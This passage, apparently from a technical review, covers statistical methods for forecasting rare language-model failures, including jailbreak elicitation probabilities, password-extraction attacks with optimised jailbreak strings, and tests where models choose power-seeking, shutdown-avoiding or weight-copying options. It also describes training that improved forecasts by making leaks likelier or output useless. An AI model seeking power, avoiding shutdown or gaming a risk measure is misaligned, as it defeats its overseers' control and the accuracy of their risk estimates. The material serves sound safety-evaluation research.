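Before new data arrive, an analyst can check whether the curve matches the extreme cases in the sample, how precise the estimate of $\xi$ is, and whether any case looks inconsistent with the rest. These checks catch many bad forecasts, but they can detect a second mechanism only if it produced at least one case in the sample.

### Fit, threshold and precision

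A goodness-of-fit test measures the distance between the curve and the data. Let $F_n(x)$ be the fraction of the $n$ exceedances at or below $x$, and $F(x)$ the fraction that the fitted curve predicts. The Anderson–Darling statistic is

$$A^2 = n\int \frac{[F_n(x)-F(x)]^2}{F(x)\,[1-F(x)]}\,dF(x).$$

The denominator is small near both ends of the distribution, so a mismatch there counts for more than the same mismatch in the middle. To judge whether $A^2$ is too large, the analyst can simulate many samples from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one, and find the fraction with a larger $A^2$ than the original sample. This fraction is the p-value, and analysts usually reject the curve if it is below 0.05.

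Even with the extra weight on the tails, a single extreme case has little effect on the test result. Suppose a sample of 10,000 from the earlier worked example contains one case from the second mechanism, with a score above 10, and the analyst fits an exponential curve to the top 500 scores. With ordinary cases only, $A^2$ averages about 0.6, and the test rejects the curve when $A^2$ exceeds 1.32. The extra case raises the average to about 0.9, so the curve usually still passes.

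The analyst can also vary the threshold. If the values above one threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, the values above any higher threshold follow one with the same $\xi$. A plot of the estimated $\xi$ against the threshold should therefore be flat, apart from noise that grows as fewer cases remain. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which fits tails to the similarity scores of documents in a search system, calls the threshold its estimator's "most consequential knob".

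The bootstrap is a common way to measure the precision of the estimate. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the exceedances, with replacement, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the estimates form an interval. For one language model's toxicity scores, Zhou obtained an interval for $\xi$ of 0.24 to 1.00 from 100 exceedances and 0.82 to 0.99 from about 1,500. The resamples contain only values already observed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about mechanisms missing from the sample.

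A formula gives the sample size needed to tell two tail shapes apart. In large samples, the standard error of the usual estimate of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, and for a difference between two models it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% probability if $\Delta$ is at least $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors, so

$$n \ge \frac{2\,(2.80)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

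When $\xi$ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 in $\xi$ between two models requires about 1,570 exceedances per model. If the top 5% of cases count as exceedances, each model needs about 31,400 cases. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires four times as many.

Forecasting also requires this much precision. With 1,570 exceedances and a true $\xi$ of zero, the 95% interval for a single model's $\xi$ is about ±0.05. At $\sigma=1$, one exceedance in a million is more than 10 above the threshold if $\xi$ is −0.05, and more than 20 above it if $\xi$ is 0.05. The forecast is uncertain by a factor of two even when the curve has the right form and no mechanism is missing.

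### A protocol with five gates

Zhou combined these checks into a protocol for comparing language models. The question was whether two models with similar average toxicity could differ in the shape of their tails. A pair of models has to pass five gates:

1. Their mean scores are practically equal, meaning that the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 on the log-odds scale.
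2. The averages of their worst tenth of scores are equal in the same sense, within ±0.20.
3. Each model has enough exceedances. The default minimum is 500, and the formula gives 1,570 for a difference of 0.10.
4. The generalized Pareto fit passes the Anderson–Darling test for both models.
5. Each estimate of $\xi$ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentiles up or down.

Even then, the shapes count as different only if their bootstrap intervals do not overlap and they differ by more than 0.10. Zhou fixed these rules before the main runs. Those runs used four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model completed 30,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier, Detoxify, gave every completion a toxicity probability.

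The gates caught three false positives. One was the apparent effect of input noise on Qwen, a difference of 0.28 in the pilot that nearly disappeared in the full run. All the pilot fits had passed the Anderson–Darling test, with p-values between 0.61 and 0.86. But each condition had only 100 exceedances, and with $\xi$ around 0.8 the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, roughly as large as the difference itself.

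Detoxify's probabilities also appeared to have heavy tails until Zhou converted them to log-odds. Before the conversion, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four estimates of $\xi$ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, and the fit test rejected the curve for three of the four models. After the conversion, with the threshold at the 99th percentile, all four fits passed. Detoxify's scores bunch up near 1 for clearly toxic texts. A fictional threat, a sports rant and a quoted argument all scored within 0.003 of one another. Knowing how the score works can prevent this mistake. *Web Scale on a Budget* rules out a positive $\xi$ from the start because its similarity scores have an upper limit.

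The last false positive depended on the threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates only at the 97th percentile, where $\xi$ differed by 0.139 and the intervals did not overlap. An analyst who reported only that threshold would have had a publishable result. But the pair failed the fifth gate because Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold changed.

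No pair passed. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had averages similar enough to compare. Their shape estimates at the 99th percentile differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. This is weak evidence that the shapes are the same, because a 99th-percentile threshold leaves only about 300 of 30,000 cases. That is below the protocol's own minimum of 500, and by the formula, 300 exceedances are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou also tested the pass criteria on artificial data with about 1,500 exceedances. The criteria detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials, but a difference of 0.10 in only about 46%.

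Zhou also scored the same completions in a way that is more relevant to absent mechanisms, by measuring how improbable each text was under another language model. With these scores, the Anderson–Darling test rejected the curve in every condition and at every threshold tried. The highest-scoring texts were a mixture of computer code, website boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers. The test could detect this mixture because the tail contained examples of each kind. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) uses the same effect to decide how many search results to give a language model. The fit gets worse when relevant passages make up a substantial share of a tail that should contain only irrelevant ones.

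### Testing for outliers from another mechanism

A mechanism with only one or two cases in the sample needs a different kind of test. The physicist Didier Sornette coined the term "dragon-king" for an extreme event that is far larger than its peers and produced by a different mechanism. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) explains that "king" refers to monarchs, whose fortunes can lie far beyond the distribution of wealth among their subjects, and "dragon" to a different kind of animal. A dragon-king may be the most important event in the data, although statisticians often discard outliers as errors.

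Whether a dragon-king is visible can depend on what the analyst measures. In Sornette's example, a stock market falls 10% on each of three successive days. The Nasdaq index falls that much in one day about once in 1,000 trading days. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in four million years, yet markets have had many crashes that large in recent decades. The days are not independent, because losses during a crash set off further selling. Sornette therefore measures the whole fall from peak to trough (the drawdown) and finds outliers that the distribution of daily returns does not show.

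Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, proposed two tests. Both assume that ordinary cases have an exponential tail, or a power-law tail, which becomes exponential after taking logarithms. For the U-test, the analyst fits the curve without the suspected cases and asks how surprising they are. If the fitted curve puts a fraction $F(x_1)$ of cases below the highest value $x_1$, the probability that the highest of $n$ cases would be at least that large is

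$$p = 1-F(x_1)^n.$$

For example, the curve for 194 British cities gives a city a chance of about 0.00053 of being as large as London. The probability that the largest of 194 cities would be that large is 0.098. Pisarenko and Sornette treat a probability below 0.10 as evidence of a dragon-king, so London just qualifies.

The DK-test compares the gaps between successive values. In an exponential tail, the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th highest values is on average $1/k$ times the scale of the tail, so the rescaled gaps $z_k = k(x_k-x_{k+1})$ all have the same average. For $r$ suspected cases among the top $n$, the test statistic is

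$$T=\frac{(z_1+\dots+z_r)/r}{(z_{r+1}+\dots+z_n)/(n-r)}.$$

If all $n$ cases come from one exponential tail, $T$ follows an F-distribution with $2r$ and $2(n-r)$ degrees of freedom, whatever the tail's scale. For a single suspect case ($r=1$), the p-value is $(1+T/(n-1))^{-(n-1)}$.

This test easily detects the case that the Anderson–Darling test usually missed. Suppose the case from the second mechanism scores 10.3 and the next highest score is 4. The gap is 6.3, and the rescaled gaps among ordinary scores average about 0.43, so $T$ is about 14.5. When the test uses the top 20 scores, the p-value is about 0.00002.

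*Black swans or dragon kings?* (Janczura and Weron, 2011) fits a curve to the values between the top 10% and the top 1%, extends it over the top 1%, and draws a confidence interval around it. If $S$ is the fitted survival function, the 95% interval at $x$ is $S(x) \pm 1.96\sqrt{S(x)(1-S(x))/n}$. A point outside the interval may be a dragon-king.

### What the outlier tests have found

Pisarenko and Sornette applied their tests to cities in 13 countries. In the main comparisons, both the U-test and the DK-test flagged London, and the DK-test also flagged Moscow and St Petersburg as a pair. Neither test flagged any city in Germany or the United States. With 13 countries and a cut-off of 0.10, chance alone would produce about one false alarm per test, so these findings are not strong evidence of a special mechanism.

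The results also depend on the choice of data. London stands out among British cities but not among urban agglomerations, which include connected suburbs. Paris stands out among French agglomerations, with a DK-test p-value of 0.007, but not among French cities. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago stand out among the 14 largest American agglomerations, but none stands out among the 39 largest. Pisarenko and Sornette suggest defining a dragon-king relative to a stated number of the next-largest cases.

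Janczura and Weron also found that the result depended on the fitted curve. No fall was an outlier when they fitted a curve to only the tail of a sample of 1,543 falls in the Nasdaq index, but nearly all of the largest 10% were outliers when they fitted the same type of curve to all the falls. They concluded that a heavier-tailed curve would describe the data better. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, interpreted the same result as evidence of two regimes with different mechanisms. The test cannot settle this disagreement, because the misfit would be the same under either explanation.

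Their results for insured losses from American catastrophes between 1990 and 2004 show that losses can pass the test without sharing a mechanism. The three largest came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and none deviated significantly from a power law fitted to the tail.

The best-known positive finding comes from financial markets. Filimonov and Sornette (2014), in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, tested for outliers among falls within a trading day in 20 stock-index futures contracts. A modified dragon-king (DK) test flagged the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in all three American contracts, but it flagged no falls in 13 of the 20 contracts. When they pooled the contracts, the original test flagged up to 400 events and the modified one flagged none. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in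 *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, later reported a mathematical error in the modified test. They still found outliers in eight of 11 American and European contracts using a different test.

Wheatley and Sornette also used simulations to measure masking, in which the presence of several outliers makes each one harder to detect. In samples of 50 from an exponential distribution, a test that starts with the largest value detected a single outlier 64% of the time. It detected a tight cluster of five outliers only 4% of the time, below its false-alarm rate of 10%. Fitting a mixture with an explicit second component detected the cluster 95% of the time.

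The outlier tests can also mislead when they assume the wrong distribution for the ordinary cases. Wheatley and Sornette drew samples of 30 from a single distribution with a tail somewhat heavier than exponential. About half the time, a standard test did not reject the exponential distribution. The outlier tests then raised false alarms in 30% to 50% of samples, instead of the intended 10%.

Proponents of dragon-kings acknowledge these difficulties. Sornette and Ouillon call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data on extreme events are scarce.

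### The shared blind spot

These tests use only the fitting sample, so they cannot detect a mechanism that produced none of the cases in that sample. In the worked example, 90% of samples contain no case from the second mechanism, and in those samples the DK-test raises an alarm 10% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Over all samples it raises an alarm about 19% of the time, close to the earlier upper bound of 20% for any test with this false-alarm rate.

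Even if the sample includes a case from a rare component whose tail falls slowly, that case may score among the ordinary ones, where no test on the scores would find it. A tester who reads the transcripts might still notice that something different had happened, as Zhou did with the code and boilerplate.

### Inferring a mechanism from one surprising case

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of inferring a new mechanism from an event that the old one could easily have produced. In a power law where the fraction of cases above $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, the largest value is more than $r$ times the second largest with probability $r^{-\alpha}$. For earthquake energies, $\alpha$ is about 2/3, so the largest earthquake would release over ten times the energy of the second largest in about 22% of catalogues, even without a special mechanism.

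Sornette and Ouillon discuss a disputed example from Parkfield, California. An extrapolation from smaller earthquakes in the area gave a largest magnitude of about 5.65 for 1972 to 2009, but an earthquake in 2004 reached 5.95. Some researchers took the difference as a sign that the 2004 earthquake was a dragon-king. But if earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, the largest one exceeds such a forecast by at least 0.3 in about 39% of catalogues. Searching many regions for a surprising earthquake makes a false discovery even more likely.

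Combining records of different lengths can create false outliers too. One study added two older floods, one from 1884 and one from more than a thousand years ago, to a 42-year record of the Colorado River. Sornette and Ouillon point out that the largest flood in millennia will naturally look anomalous beside four decades of ordinary ones.

Assuming the wrong mechanism can make a forecast too low. Some seismologists hold that a large fault tends to produce earthquakes of a characteristic size. According to Sornette and Ouillon, hazard calculations for the Tohoku region of Japan relied on this idea and treated a magnitude 9.0 earthquake as essentially impossible there before one struck in March 2011.

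The case for a second mechanism is stronger when evidence other than the size distribution supports it. In *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024) still argue that some great earthquakes are dragon-kings, drawing on simulations of how faults break. In these simulations, some ruptures stop by themselves at magnitudes up to about 6.5, while others continue until a strong barrier stops them. A simpler example comes from the German electricity market, where Janczura and Weron found price outliers only at night. They traced these outliers to days with extreme negative prices, which probably arose when wind farms produced a lot of power and demand was very low.

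## Tests of language-model forecasts on larger held-out sets

A mechanism absent from the fitting sample may still appear in a larger one. In held-out-scale validation, an analyst fits the curve to a small sample and compares the forecast with a much larger set that was not used in the fit. Flood records are seldom long enough for this, but a language-model tester can generate hundreds of thousands of prompts.

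### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts in this way. Their procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, starts from the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ evaluation queries and converts it into an elicitation score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, one in a thousand gives −1.9, one half gives 0.37, and 0.99 gives 4.6.

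The analyst sorts the scores, estimates the survival function at the $i$-th highest as $i/(m+1)$, and fits the line $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$ to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting $S$ equal to $1/n$ gives the forecast of the worst score among $n$ queries:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The slope $a$ is negative, and the forecast $Q_p(n)$ satisfies $-\log Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$, a power law in the number of queries $n$. Suppose $a$ is −5 and the worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies $-\log Q_p(n)$ by 0.63, so the forecast is 0.00016 for 10,000 queries, 0.004 for 100,000 and 0.03 for a million.

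A straight line is the right curve if the shape parameter $\xi$ of the scores is zero. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect a straight line. During training, the logarithm of a language model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training effort. Taking the worst of $n$ queries is a little like optimising for $n$ steps, so the worst score might follow a similar line. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends on how well it does in tests.

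### Tests on dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals was given a single instruction and wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. They measured the probability that a target model would answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the extrapolation ratio ran from 10 to 900.

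The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.67 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores and used it to predict the maximum. This log-normal baseline had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries reduced the baseline's average error by only 0.08, because ordinary queries mostly determine the fitted distribution. The same increase reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error from about 2.0 to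 1.3.

The difference was larger for forecasts of how often queries would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, such as 0.5, that almost no evaluation query had reached. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.7 for the baseline. Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, which a developer with only one set can't do, halved the Gumbel-tail error, so sampling noise caused much of it.

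A model can give the same harmful information in many ways, so a test for one specific sentence can miss it. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest value in the evaluation set. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the highest probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the larger set.

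### Tests on misaligned choices

In the other main experiment, which used no hostile queries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. Jones and colleagues then asked the model 107 two-option questions under these prompts. One option in each question was misaligned, meaning it was a power-seeking action, an attempt to avoid shutdown, or an attempt to copy the model's weights elsewhere. The forecast of the misaligned option's highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

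Many of those forecasts were easy, because some evaluation prompt had already made the model prefer the misaligned option. On questions where no prompt had done so, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When the score combined ten questions instead of one, the two methods did about equally well. The method's advantage was therefore smaller where a developer would most need a forecast.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries under a fixed budget, a cheaper one that could write more queries or a more expensive one that could write better ones. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

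### Why the forecasts tended to be too high

In these attack-writing tests, Jones and colleagues noticed that forecasts were slightly too high on average and that the excess grew with the length of the extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this bias to how the method fits the line. On average, a fraction $i/(m+1)$ of all possible cases score above the $i$-th highest in the sample, so the method's estimate of survival is unbiased. But the method fits the line to the logarithm of that fraction, and the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. The method therefore treats the top scores, especially the highest, as less rare than they are, and the fitted scores climb too fast with rarity. Regressing log survival on the score, rather than the score on log survival, makes them climb even faster.

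For ten points from a large sample with an exponential tail, the average excess over the actual maximum is

$$0.318\,\log R + 0.061,$$

where $R$ is the extrapolation ratio and the unit is the rise in score when cases become $e$ times rarer. At a ratio of 100, the excess is about 1.5. The average forecast then equals the expected worst score among 4.6 times as many cases, so a forecast for 90,000 queries would on average suit about 410,000.

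The results for single misaligned-choice questions fit this account. Forecasts were too low less often at higher ratios:

| Evaluation queries | Queries forecast for | Extrapolation ratio | Forecasts too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 90 | 28.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 26.6% |
| 100 | 90,000 | 900 | 17.4% |

The arithmetic of the fit explains why the longest extrapolations erred on the safe side most often. The excess would be there whatever lay further out in the tail, so it is not a reason for reassurance. Schwarzer and Niekum derive plotted positions that remove the bias exactly for any given number of points. This method cannot remove the noise. For a fitting sample of 44 and a ratio of about 20, they prove that no forecast that shifts and rescales with the top ten scores can reduce the mean squared noise by more than about half.

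### Forecasts that were too low

Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in the opposite direction on prompts from real users. They used 85,601 prompts that moderation labels mark as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that a model would begin its response with a word on a list of offensive words. They tested six Qwen3 and five Gemma 3 models, fitting the line to the top ten of 44 prompts and repeating each test 200 times with new random draws.

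For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and for nine of the eleven it was more than ten times. These errors are larger than typical because they come from each model's worst size. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. Among the Gemma models, the true value was 55 times the forecast for the smallest, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

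The fitting procedure was unchanged and still biased forecasts upwards, so something else must have outweighed that bias. It could have been a tail heavier than exponential, or a kind of prompt that was missing from the 44. Schwarzer and Niekum did not separate these two explanations for these models. Jones and colleagues most likely got a different result because one model wrote all their queries for a given substance from one instruction, so the evaluation queries probably resembled the worst deployment queries. WildChat prompts come from many people with many different aims, and 44 prompts cover few of those aims. Jones and colleagues also used at least 100 evaluation queries each time.

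Forecasts from real prompts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast for 50,000 and found that the forecasts were too high on average for four of five risk scores, including one based on the same list of offensive words. They suggest that some of these scores have a ceiling, in which case the highest deployment scores stay near it while the forecast line continues past it.

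Their password game isolates the effect of a component missing from the sample. A system prompt gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal the password, and each user prompt tries to extract it. For each password, 932 of the 935 test prompts follow four families of jailbreak templates. The other three, or 0.32%, end in strings that a search procedure optimised to make the model leak the password. In about 87% of random splits, the fitting sample of 44 prompts contains none of these three, so all of them are among the remaining 891. Before any further training, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, had a mean squared error of 3.08, equivalent to about 1.8 orders of magnitude. When the fitting sample came only from the mildest family of templates and the deployment set from the others, the error rose to 13.83, or about 3.7 orders of magnitude.

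### Training the model to fit the forecast

Fitting a better curve won't improve the forecast if scores on common prompts carry no information about scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. In their forecastability training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small fitting sample and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the fitting sample, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

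A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous. In an early run with no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum address this mainly by letting a prompt's score influence training only when the resulting change would lower that score.

With this safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the password secret reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The second main test used a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without hitting traps. Only about 0.15% of the grids had traps, so a fitting sample of 96 grids usually had none. Here the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training to improve the agent's performance (15). After a simple correction to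 both sets of forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

Much of this kind of improvement can come from lowering the scores and narrowing their spread. Forecastability training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a compressed tail makes large errors less likely. In a later version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. When Schwarzer and Niekum restored the original spread of the scores, the factor was 0.2, so the forecast was worse than before training. They note that other adjustments are possible. A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the scores can move, reduced the error by factors of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. After adjusting for spread, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2.

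Training on a measure of risk can also make the measure meaningless. Training improved the forecasts in all 12 of the first runs on WildChat prompts, and at one model size it reduced the total squared error by a factor of about 200. But the trained models began every reply with asterisks, and those that Schwarzer and Niekum checked gave no usable answer to any of 16 ordinary questions. A penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had applied to the wrong word position. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for the method. With the gentler training and the penalty in the right position, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally.

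A model might also learn to leak the password later in its reply, where a score based on the first word would miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 full replies from each of a group of larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first word. The trained model leaked it in none. A developer who trains on a risk score would need independent checks like this.

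Forecastability training also needs examples of the rare prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and grids, but the kinds of attack and trap were the same as in the training sets. If a mechanism is missing from the training sets as well as the sample, training does not directly make the model's scores for that mechanism easier to forecast.

### Unseen queries and repeated sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran a held-out test without fitting a tail curve. They used another model, Grok-3, to reword each of 309 harmful requests from a standard benchmark 25 times. For each of the 7,725 rewordings, they estimated the probability of a harmful response by importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them.

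They put a random 30% of the rewordings in an evaluation set and the other 70% in a deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the fraction of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues found that this formula predicted the results on the deployment set well at various thresholds.

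The test was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the two shared nearly all their subject matter. The probability that all 25 rewordings of a given request were in the deployment set was $0.7^{25}$, or about 0.00013, so there was only about a 4% chance that any of the 309 requests was missing from the evaluation set. Splitting by request instead of by rewording would have tested the forecast on new topics. The formula also cannot extrapolate, because it gives zero probability to any value above the highest in the evaluation set.

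Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. The test therefore included queries with very different probabilities, but no new subjects.

Forecasters can also extrapolate over repeated attempts at the same query. Jones and colleagues cite Hughes and others (2024), who found that the fraction of benchmark queries that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts. If each query has its own probability $p$ of a harmful response, the expected fraction of queries with at least one harmful response in $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over the queries.

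A few attempts per query may not be enough to predict the fraction of queries that will fail at least once over many more attempts. Suppose half the queries have $p = 0.0001$ and the other half never fail. After 100 attempts each, about 0.5% of the queries will have failed at least once. If instead every query has $p = 0.00005$, the fraction is also about 0.5%. After 100,000 attempts, it is about 50% in the first case and 99% in the second. A tester would struggle to distinguish the two cases after only 100 attempts, because almost no query fails twice in either.

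Angell and colleagues found that large differences between models sometimes appear only after many attempts. When they took each model's single most predictable response to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests, and Phi-4 to 1.0%. After 10,000 random samples per request, the figures were 74% for Llama, 64% for Qwen and 27% for Phi-4.

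### What a passed test proves

A held-out set of $N$ cases has probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$ of missing a component with share $\epsilon$. In the earlier two-mechanism example, a held-out set ten times as large as the fitting sample misses the second mechanism with probability $0.99999^{100{,}000}$, or 37%. If it does, the worst held-out score will be close to the 5 that the line predicts. The forecast then passes the test, even though its prediction for ten million cases is too low by 5.

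If the held-out set contains a case from the second mechanism, the worst score is at least 10. Noise alone typically causes an error of about 1 at this ratio, so the tester would notice. To have a 95% chance of including such a case, the tester needs about 300,000 held-out cases, or 30 times the fitting sample.

The next table applies the formula to a forecast from 1,000 queries, a held-out set of 90,000 and a deployment of one billion.

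| Share of the component | Chance that the fitting sample has none | Chance that the held-out set has at least one | Expected cases in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99.99% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 59% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 8.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 0.09% | 10 |

The test is therefore good at finding mechanisms that are rare in the fitting sample but common in the held-out set. For an extrapolation ratio $R$, the chance that the fitting sample misses a component and the held-out set includes it is highest when the component's share $\epsilon$ is about $\log(1+R)/N$. At the sizes in the password game, this share is 0.34% and the chance is about 82%. Schwarzer and Niekum chose 0.32%, which was sensible because they wanted the pretrained forecast to fail. A developer who doesn't know a hidden mechanism's share can't choose the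 sample sizes to suit it.

If a held-out set of 90,000 queries contains no example of a mechanism, the rule of three limits the mechanism's share of queries to about one in 30,000, with 95% confidence. A deployment of one billion queries could still contain about 33,000 cases. This limit depends only on the 90,000 queries, so it would hold without any forecast. The forecast's accuracy supports the fitted curve over the range tested, but it does not lower the limit for a mechanism missing from both sets.

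A forecast can also pass because two errors cancel. At a ratio of 100, the fitting bias raises the average forecast by about 1.5 units. If a component absent from the sample raised the worst score by the same amount, the average forecast would look accurate. Using the corrected plotted positions would expose the problem.

### Reused queries

Counting the tests can overstate how much independent evidence there is. Jones and colleagues kept each fitting sample separate from its own test set, and within each setting they divided the queries into non-overlapping groups. But all the settings for a given substance used the same pool of at most 100,000 queries. Such a pool has room for only one test with 50,000 or more deployment queries, so the tests at 50,000, 60,000 and so on up to 90,000 shared most of their queries. With 19 substances and four models, there were at most 76 forecasts at 90,000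 deployment queries for each size of evaluation set, and the four models answered the same queries.

If no query in the pool triggers a mechanism, every test drawn from that pool will miss it, however many times the analyst splits the queries. If one query in 100,000 triggers the mechanism on average, a pool of 100,000 queries will miss it 37% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum made 200 random draws for each setting, which reduces the noise from splitting but does not remove this limitation.

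Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in up to 500,000 queries. They built these larger sets by sampling from the pool with replacement, so the sets contained repeats but no new kinds of query. They acknowledge that this sampling slightly understates the risk for sets larger than the pool.

### The ratio tested and the depth relied on

Jones and colleagues say that they extrapolated the number of queries by at most three orders of magnitude, and that a developer could have run the larger sets as evaluations. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model or changes in the kinds of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to one billion is an extrapolation by a factor of one million, over 1,000 times the largest factor they tested. They write that extending a forecast to billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot",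 which is true of the distance on the plot.

In a summary of the work, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and someone measuring only above that layer would see no sign of it.

Fitting the line to 100 queries and checking it on 100,000 would not show whether a line fitted to 100,000 queries holds for 100 million. Both forecasts extrapolate by a factor of 1,000, but they cover different parts of the tail.

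Schwarzer and Niekum's WildChat results show how much depth can matter. Using a single model and the score based on offensive words, they kept the ratio at 10 and varied the size of the fitting sample. The average error, in units of the local rise in score for each factor of $e$ in rarity, was −2.53 with 1,000 fitting prompts, +0.35 with 5,000 and +3.38 with 25,000. A test with 5,000 prompts would have suggested that the method worked well, but the forecasts were too low with 1,000 and too high with 25,000. For another score, which measured how improbable a whole response was, the average error fell as the sample grew, from +1.32 to −0.66 to −2.14. A developer would have been safest assuming that a test result held only near the depth tested.

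### Scoring underestimates

Average absolute error treats forecasts that are too high and too low as equally bad, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would usually worry more about a forecast that is too low. Jones and colleagues therefore report how often forecasts were too low. That frequency alone is not a good target, because a forecaster can bring it to zero by always predicting the worst possible outcome. Schwarzer and Niekum argue for making the forecast as accurate as possible and then openly adding a safety margin. They object to relying on a bias to provide that margin, because the size of the bias changes with the ratio, the number of points and the shape of the tail.

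A forecaster can build in the margin by forecasting an upper limit that the worst score should stay below 95% of the time. The matching penalty is 19 times as large per unit when the limit is too low as when it is too high. The expected penalty is lowest when the limit is the true 95th percentile of the worst score, so a forecaster gains nothing by setting it higher.

Checking such a limit takes many independent tests, but few tests are independent when queries are reused. If the 19 substances counted as independent tests and the worst score stayed below the limit in all of them, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the limit fails less than about 15% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 5% of the time would take 59 independent tests without a failure. The result would still apply only to deployments of about the same size as the held-out sets and with the same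 mix of queries.

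## Forecasts compared with what deployed systems did

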